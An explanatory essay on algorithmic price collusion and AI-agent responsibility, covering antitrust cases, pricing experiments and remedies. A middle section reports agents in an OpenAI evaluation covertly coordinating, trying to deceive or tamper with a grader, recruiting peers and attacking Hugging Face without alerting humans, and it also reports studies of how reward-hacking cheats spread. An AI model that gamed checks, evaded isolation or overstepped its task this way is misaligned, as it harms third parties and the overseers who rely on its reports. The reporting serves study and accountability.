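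Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In markets without GPT, prices usually fell for about 30 rounds and then stopped changing, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. This would explain why prices tended to be higher when Gemini was added, but the evidence for particular mixtures is weak. Each mixture was tested in 20 games, and only the low result for the mixture with one seller of each model remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only narrowly.

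The Gemini and Claude result counts against Carissimo and colleagues' view that high prices require designers to coordinate their settings. Two companies built these models separately, yet together they took 92 per cent of the extra profit. However, Lee gave all the sellers the same prompt, which separate owners would be unlikely to do.

Mixed markets also make it harder to decide whom to blame. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. Gemini's high opening price seems to have kept prices high, but the DeepSeek sellers, which only followed, each earned more than a Gemini seller, by about a quarter of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Lee points out that a rule would therefore catch different sellers depending on whether it targeted whoever led prices up or whoever gained most.

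### Why courts look for an agreement

High prices alone don't break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read this as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

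Two petrol station owners across the road from each other can see each other's prices. Each may keep prices high because they expect the other to match any cut. Neither has promised anything, and a court that punished them would have to order each to ignore the other's prices. Clark and Ershov add that it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and that a human manager's pricing rule exists only in the manager's head. Authorities have therefore looked for communication between competitors.

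A plaintiff who has no direct proof of an agreement must show parallel conduct and also what courts call "plus factors". These include a motive to fix prices, behaviour that would make no sense for a seller competing alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. For pricing software, this makes it important to separate three arrangements:

- **Independent learners.** Each firm runs its own program, and prices rise as the programs adapt to each other, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software unilaterally would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.
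- **One vendor's tool.** Competitors separately license the same program. Each licence is an agreement, but with the vendor and not with a competitor.
- **Pooled private data.** Competitors send the vendor confidential information, and each gets recommendations that draw on everyone's. Plaintiffs call this a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, with the vendor as the hub. To win on that theory they must also show a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves.

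The best-known US cases allege the third arrangement. The defendants usually reply that it was only the second.

### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and, ProPublica reported, sued six of the largest US landlords, all users of the software, the following January. According to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the complaint alleged that RealPage based its recommendations on confidential information from competing landlords and discouraged them from setting rents independently. The Justice Department (2025) also alleged that RealPage had used its contracts and the data they brought in to monopolise the market for such software. Prosecutors said one landlord told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software.

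*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* presents the case as one in which pricing systems learned to behave like a cartel. But the complaint is about a program passing on the benefit of rivals' private data, which it could do without learning anything.

RealPage and the department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It restricts the data the software may use. According to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*, it includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. The allegations remain unproven, and RealPage denies breaking the law. Its lawyer says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Greystar, one of the landlords, had settled in August 2025, according to MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. The federal deal left other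 suits by state attorneys general and tenants in place. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* described the RealPage litigation as partly settled but ongoing.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Cendyn owns Rainmaker, a program that recommends room rates to casino-hotels. Guests sued Cendyn and its hotel customers over prices in Las Vegas and, separately, in Atlantic City, and two appeals courts reached opposite results.

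The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had conspired with one another. By the appeal they had dropped that claim and relied only on the hotels' separate licences, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The Ninth Circuit rejected the case in August 2025 (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). The judges found nothing in the complaint to suggest that the licences limited any hotel's ability to compete. They did not accept that higher prices trigger antitrust scrutiny just because several competitors had chosen the same supplier. The full court refused to rehear the case in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026.

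In the Atlantic City case, the guests kept their claim that the hotels conspired with one another. They allege that six casino-hotels continuously sent Rainmaker their private prices and occupancy figures, and that each knew the others were doing the same. Hotels could reject a recommended rate only with a special override, and Cendyn scored them on how often they used it. The guests also allege that the hotels accepted 90 per cent of recommendations, and their complaint quotes a Cendyn executive who advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

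A trial judge dismissed the case because the complaint did not show a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. It gave weight to the fact that casino-hotels also earn money from guests' gambling, so they have a strong reason to cut rates when rooms are empty. Yet according to the complaint, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by 22 per cent. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion. That seems too strong, since independent sellers in a small market may also avoid starting a price war, as the judges acknowledged.

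The judges rejected the idea that competitors break the law merely by using the same software. They asked whether a man called Bob could lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, a comparison they took from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. If Bob can't do it, an algorithm probably can't either. This test covers software that pools competitors' data, whether or not the software learns, but it doesn't cover two learning algorithms that never share data.

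Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, say the two rulings may conflict. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* calls the alleged pooling of confidential data an important variable. But the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) says the Las Vegas complaint also involved the hotels' private data. The clearer difference is that only the Atlantic City guests still claimed on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another.

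Neither court examined the software, because at this stage judges assume the facts in a complaint are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation. The Third Circuit said it was drawing no conclusions about how Rainmaker works, and the Atlantic City guests now have to prove their case.

### Petrol in California, hamburgers in Chicago

In 2025 California passed AB 325, which PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes as a ban on shared pricing algorithms. In June 2026, in one of the first cases under the law, drivers sued petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum, BP and 7-Eleven, which together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The complaint targets the adopters of a pricing tool from the vendor Kalibrate. It alleges that the tool adjusted their prices automatically using confidential data they had shared,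 and added as much as 22 cents to a gallon of petrol and 33 cents to a gallon of diesel. The common program and pooled data, which the German records could not show, are so far only allegations.

In October 2026, customers sued McDonald's in a federal court in Chicago over the "pricing engine" it supplies to its franchised restaurants. According to the complaint, separate owners run 95 per cent of the company's US restaurants and should compete with one another, but McDonald's presses them to follow the engine's recommendations or risk losing their franchises. McDonald's says that its franchisees set their own prices and that AI does not set the price of any menu item.

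Claims Journal quotes Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, as saying the restaurants don't plausibly compete with each other, because their rivals are other chains. If he is right, the suit could fail even if every restaurant follows the engine. If the customers are right about the pressure, the restaurant owners had less choice than the landlords or hotels in the other cases, because they could lose their business if they refused.

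New York went further and barred landlords from using algorithmic pricing tools, but in September 2026 RealPage persuaded a federal judge to block the law. The judge ruled that the state could not prohibit normal commercial conduct merely because software makes it easier.

### Banning certain algorithms

None of these cases gives a court a way to deal with independent learners. Clark and Ershov describe a proposal by the economist Joseph Harrington and others to prohibit certain pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. Unlike a manager's pricing rule, a program's is in its code, so an authority could inspect it or test it on simulated markets before launch. The authority might, for example, flag a program that starts a price war whenever a rival undercuts it.

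This would make the firm that designs or installs the program responsible, and no one would have to prove a conspiracy. But the list would be hard to write. Asker and colleagues' programs charged high prices with no memory of what rivals had done, so they could not have retaliated. In Lee's experiment, once Gemini and Claude sellers had settled, they cut their prices only about one time in five after a rival newly undercut them. A ban on retaliation would miss the first group and probably much of the second, and it might catch a shop that just matches its neighbour's prices.

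A test before launch could also mislead inspectors. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs lost most of their price increase when paired with unfamiliar rivals, so a program might pass the test and then settle at high prices with its usual rival.

### Auditing prices

Auditors can work from prices without seeing any code, so they can study both independent learners and shared tools. The German study shows how much they can learn when a country records every price and some sellers adopt pricing software earlier than others. But *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* points out that these audits find collusion only after customers have paid the higher prices. Audits also can't show by themselves who caused the collusion.

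Clark and Ershov warn that the public records created by Germany's disclosure rules also give pricing programs training data and perfect information about their rivals. One response to weak evidence about causes is to shift the burden of proof. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of collusion grew, firms might in some cases have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of extending liability to outside suppliers of the algorithms.

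### Limiting shared data

The RealPage settlement addresses pooled data most directly. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists its terms. Any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop surveying the market for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*, it must also stop using competitors' private data when it recommends prices.

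A regulator can enforce these limits through one vendor, without studying each landlord's decisions or deciding what a competitive rent would be. Landlords can keep using the software to forecast demand. Critics object that the limits don't address the main problem. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing".

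The experiments support part of that objection. Calvano and colleagues' programs used only each other's past prices, which any shopper can see, and the sellers in Hansen and colleagues' model ignored their rivals. Limits on private data would have changed neither result. Such limits may still be right for RealPage, where the complaint was about private data.

### Changing how the programs learn

Engineers could also build the remedy into the learning method. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes CURB, a system that compares a program's pricing after its rival cooperates with its pricing after its rival defects. It measures the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a program always charges either 1.78 or 1.54. It charges 1.78 nine times in ten after its rival keeps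 its price up, but only two times in ten after its rival cuts its price. The probability of each price differs by 0.7 between the two cases, so the distance is half of 1.4, or 0.7.

CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength and subtracts the result from the program's reward. With a strength of 0.5, the penalty is 0.35, more than the 0.322 that a seller earns in Calvano and colleagues' market when both sellers charge 1.775. The CURB researchers proved that, for two players and under certain assumptions, a strong enough penalty leaves no stable outcome that depends on threats of punishment. In their experiments, the penalty substantially reduced collusion, including between programs built on neural networks.

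Unlike rules that a shopping platform imposes on its sellers, this method needs no central authority to run the market. Each program needs only information about its rival's actions. But the method can also penalize ordinary competition. A seller that lowered its price when its rival did would be penalized, unless both were already at the competitive price and stayed there.

Firms also have little reason to add the penalty, because they would give up the chance of higher profits and customers couldn't see that they had done so. A law could require it, but an inspector would need access to each firm's training code and would have to check again whenever the firm retrained its program.

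## AI agents whose interaction nobody planned

Sellers who install pricing software know that rivals will react to it, even if they can't tell how. But learners can also interact when nobody has engineered it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test designed to keep its programs apart, and hundreds of them ended up working together to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

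The programs were *agents*, language models that can run commands on a computer and work on a task for hours or days. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. The main independent account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to exchange messages through a software service they all used. By 13 July these agents had posted more than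 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

In the first message on the main board, an agent with an impossible task asked for help. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some flaws that offer no way to reach the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

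Findings spread quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and they soon worked out how to produce flags without using the flaws. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their records and fail them for skipping the flaws. Over the next two days, most of the work on the board went into finding ways to fool or tamper with that grader. The attack on Hugging Face began with a search for information about the grader. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had.

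The agents also took on roles. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became a coordinator that sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would help the rest learn about the grader.

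Communication habits also spread among agents, though not always at the first attempt. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own because too many messages were piling up in one place, and this one caught on. Later on 10 July an agent inspected a third mailbox and set up its own on the same pattern, which is METR's earliest clear case of copying rather than reinvention.

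METR had an AI model classify the goals in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several tags per agent. It tagged 97 as looking for information about the grader or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

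These findings have limits. Most of the records were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them, and found it making mistakes and adopting the agents' point of view. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

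The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. Those questions matter most for deciding who engineered what, and OpenAI itself is the main source on them.

### Was any of this learning?

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often called *weights*, and on the text in front of it. Training changes the weights, and every later copy inherits the change. When an agent adapts within a task, only the text changes. It reads that one method has failed and tries another, but the next agent starts with the same weights and no memory of this. The networks that learned to identify their opponents within a single prisoner's dilemma game adapted in this second way.

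It was not clear at first which kind of adaptation had produced the attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, suspected in early August that the key fact was that OpenAI had been training a new model at the time. OpenAI's technical report, published later that month, separates two periods and identifies the July runs as evaluations, which measure a model without changing its weights. The coordinator's assignments and the mailboxes were therefore adaptation within a task.

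The board made that adaptation unusually durable, though. An agent's memory ends with its run, but its messages stayed and later agents built on them, so the group accumulated knowledge without any change to a model's weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to one of the company's internal systems.

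The weights had changed earlier, during training. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach and left a note on the shared service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this, inferred that they weren't alone on the service and began to write their own. OpenAI found that training then reinforced this use of improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious forms, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The company thinks the behaviour began when its models generalised from an official tool that it had given them for working in teams.

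This was co-training, though nobody had set it up as such. The evidence is OpenAI's own retrospective reading of its models' reasoning. If OpenAI is right, the readiness to look for other agents and use them was partly in the weights by July. The agents' methods and division of labour came from what they read on the board.

### Influence or selection?

By METR's count, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack once it was under way. The agents may have influenced one another. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which a researcher decides which agents see others misbehave.

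In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The models' weights were fixed, so any change in behaviour had to come from what the agents read.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Suppose a program should add two numbers, but one test expects 2 + 2 to give 5, so a correct program fails. An agent can cheat by writing a program that adds normally except when both inputs are 2. The instructions forbade such cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

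Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's previous work. The system automatically marked a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents had cheated, so the 4 per cent is not a neutral baseline. Teams that stayed honest may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. In later experiments Vaid dealt with this by planting the record and changing one thing at a time. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used.

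| Change to what the agent saw | Cheating before the change | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Add one accepted cheat to the record | 44% | 96% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 96% | 81% |
| Add a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Present the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's | 100% | 86% |

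Vaid chose which agents saw the cheat, so the first row shows a causal influence and not a selection effect. The remaining rows are about why the cheat spread, and their evidence is more mixed than the paper's comparison with human social norms suggests. Most agents still cheated when they thought the code was their own earlier work, so much of the effect does not require a teammate. They may simply have learned from the code that the cheat worked, after every honest solution had failed.

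But having a method also explains only part of the cheating. When Vaid gave lone agents the sentence about acceptance and no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author's name raised cheating only from 4 to 12 in 60. Naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. Agents seem to have cheated most when they had both a working method and a reason to think that only passing the visible tests counted.

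Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

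Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. So one bad example can spread through a large group, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

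The influence also faded once an agent's conversation ended. When the record for the first problem showed an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent when the record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This pattern would be expected from adaptation within a task. A message board or shared library can prolong the effect by keeping the example visible.

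At Google DeepMind, a shared library spread cheating among 100 research agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered a weakness in the proof checker. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

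Vaid's results make it plausible that messages on OpenAI's board drew in agents that would otherwise have stayed out. They can't show how many, because the experiments involved a harmless trick in short programming problems and most used a single model. Behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The same message can therefore have quite different effects depending on how a designer trained the model that reads it.

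### "Entirely foreseeable"

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames it on people's decisions rather than a machine running amok. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable weaknesses, without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have, carried on despite evidence that its remaining protections were too weak, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. California attributes this conduct to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80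 times during testing.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and unlawful business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Under the first, it argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety deceived the public, and under the second, that the company's practices endanger the public. Neither argument requires that anyone intended the agents to cooperate, and California already bars the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

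Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, lists the remedies sought as a court order to stop the practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices and change how it works (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), which could cost it far more.

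OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. His reply is mostly about what OpenAI did afterwards. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, that may help California's case, unless they did so only after July.

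OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that diverted other agents from their goals. But the same report contains much of the evidence that the incident was foreseeable. By 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

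On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI then took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board in a different way.

OpenAI responded before the attack, but it treated the problem as a security fault in one piece of software. By its own account, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but it was much easier to predict that agents which had repeatedly found ways to reach one another and the internet would do so again. That is probably enough for California's argument,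 if a court accepts the facts.

### Unplanned contact under chosen conditions

OpenAI tried to keep these agents apart, which required deliberate engineering, but the separation failed and led to an outcome OpenAI did not intend. Learners can therefore interact without anyone designing them to.

Yet OpenAI had set nearly all the conditions the agents worked under. It had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. It gave some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow, ran tens of thousands at once on a shared service, and switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity. Most of these choices had ordinary reasons. For example, a test of a model's full capabilities would reveal little if a filter stopped the model from trying. Each choice might also have been harmless alone, so it is hard to single out one as the cause.

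The impossible tasks are different, because OpenAI gained nothing from them. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be exploited as intended. Removing the tasks that no model had solved might have removed most of the reason to start a board, though some of those tasks would have been very hard rather than impossible. Teams that train language models on their own problems had already found that whether training works can depend on a simple filter for bad problems. This test had no such filter, and agents whose tasks had no honest solution kept looking for other ways to score.

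OpenAI also found afterwards, in a preliminary result, that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the same model would have behaved very differently with safeguards OpenAI already had, although OpenAI would then have learned less from the test about what the model could do without restraint.

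After the attack, OpenAI removed the research model from use. It also paused reinforcement learning of new models for two weeks to strengthen its test environments and monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. It could do this because it owned every agent on the message board. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If agents with different owners met on a public service, each owner could change its own agents' training, budgets and instructions, but none could shut down the whole group.

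## When no one chose the outcome, who is responsible?

When agents belong to different owners, each owner controls only part of the group, so it is hard to say who is to blame for what the group does. Philosophers have argued for two decades about a simpler case, where a single machine learns to do something nobody taught it.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual how it will behave, and the user relies on this to control it. The manual therefore usually determines who meets these conditions. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects a candle to explode.

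A machine that keeps learning also keeps changing its behaviour, so no manual can fully describe it. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The building's owner gave no wrong command. The manufacturer may have proved that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted what it would do that day. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and calls this a *responsibility gap*. Society must either accept such gaps or give up learning machines, and he does not think it will give them up.

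In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a different point. Much of the later debate is about whether it is a different point.

Matthias also argues that as the designer's influence over a learning machine shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows. In the office tower, those surroundings are mostly people going to work, who aren't trying to train the lift. When two programs learn from each other, a large part of each one's surroundings is a program that somebody else designed and can change. Some of the control that one designer loses therefore passes to the other, who may not know they have it.

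### One gap, several gaps or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new machines. On a view like this, the stranded executive can hold the lift company responsible by asking it for an explanation, an apology or a repair, even if nobody there deserves blame.

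*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that "responsibility" covers several things, any one of which can be missing while the others are present.

| Gap | What becomes harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Fairly blaming someone for a wrong | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
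| Moral accountability | Explaining one's own actions to others | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that relied on software |
| Public accountability | Getting an explanation from a public body | A government bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and meeting a duty to prevent harm | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of what they build |

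By this division, Matthias described only the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that learning is not the only cause of this gap. A self-driving car may depend on a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, a standards agency and a licensing authority. Each may have contributed a little to a crash and may have a good excuse. This *problem of many hands* is older than machine learning, since large bureaucracies and companies have it too. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that this problem and people's habit of blaming the computer were eroding accountability for computer systems.

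Some philosophers think we can live with the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts that nobody is to blame, as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for AI. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some gaps, because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option wrongs someone, though setting the price of petrol is not such a choice.

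A more direct reply to Matthias is that unpredictability excuses only people who had no reason to expect it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. Matthias's lift manufacturer chose a method that learns from its mistakes, so it had good reason to expect mistakes.

### Hilbert's chain of choices

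Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the journal PNAS in October, develops this kind of reply into a general argument that somebody is always responsible:

1. Every machine-learning system has an objective, which people specify before it learns anything.
2. People make further choices when they train, deploy, use and oversee the system.
3. Whatever the system does results from these choices, even if nobody wanted that particular result.
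4. Responsibility follows the choices. A person bears more of it if they intended something close to the result, or could have foreseen that kind of harm.

Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, wants to give courts a practical method. It sorts the choices into five layers, which apply to a shop's pricing program as follows:

| Layer | Who usually chooses | Example for a pricing program |
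|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investor or developer | Maximise the shop's long-run profit |
| 1. Training | Developer | Learning rate, exploration, training partners |
| 2. Deployment | The company that puts the program to work | Which products it prices, and within what limits |
| 3. Use | User | Day-to-day instructions |
| 4. Oversight | User or operator | Watching for harm and correcting it |

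At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the choice, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of the damages should be. If nobody can separate the parties' contributions to the harm, the victim can claim the full damages from any of them. Lawyers call this *joint and several liability*.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. A die's manufacturer chooses how many sides it has and how to balance them, but not which number comes up. Suppose a six-sided die causes damage whenever it shows the same number five times in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08 per cent. (Hilbert gives 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the chance for one particular number.) The manufacturer can't know when this will happen but can warn buyers that it might. A buyer who has been warned and rolls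 anyway takes on much of the responsibility.

The first premise is true of ordinary machine learning, but it proves little. Every shop wants to make a profit, and nobody would blame a shop for a harm just because its pricing program aims for one. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which allows responsibility to shrink. Hilbert writes that the chain of choices is never broken, only "more or less attenuated". If it is attenuated enough, each person's share of responsibility may be too small for anyone to deserve blame, which is the situation Matthias described.

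Matthias and Hilbert disagree less than their titles suggest. Matthias asks who could have foreseen that this lift would strand this executive, whereas Hilbert would ask about the general risk that a lift that learns by trial and error will sometimes strand people.

Hilbert concedes four gaps, which concern the legal system and not the principle:

- **Shares.** When one company supplies data, another trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, it is hard to prove how much each contributed. Hilbert suggests borrowing from US law on toxic waste, under which each contributor is liable for its share and has to prove otherwise. Another model is the fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60 per cent of its awards without any finding that a vaccine was the cause.
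- **Proof.** Victims can't see inside a model with billions of parameters. Courts could presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company try to show that it took adequate care.
- **Timing.** Product liability law looks at the product as it was on the day of sale, but some faults appear only later.
- **Speed.** Lawsuits take years, so Hilbert wants a specialised agency that can act sooner.

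These remedies assume that several companies contributed to a single system. Rival learners are two complete systems, each with its own chain of choices. Hilbert says the principle will still hold when AIs direct other AIs, but rivals don't direct each other.

### Two shops and the harm between them

Suppose two shops, Ash and Birch, each buy a pricing program from a different designer. Neither program does any harm alone, because if the rival shop sets its price by hand, the price stays at the competitive level of about $1.47. When both shops run their programs, the price settles at about $1.78. These prices come from Calvano and colleagues' market. Simulated programs that trained together showed coordination specific to that pair.

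If 1,000 people a day consider buying, about 832 buy at the higher price. Each pays about $0.30 more than the competitive price of $1.47, and together they pay about $250 a day extra. Another 110 would have bought at the competitive price but now go without.

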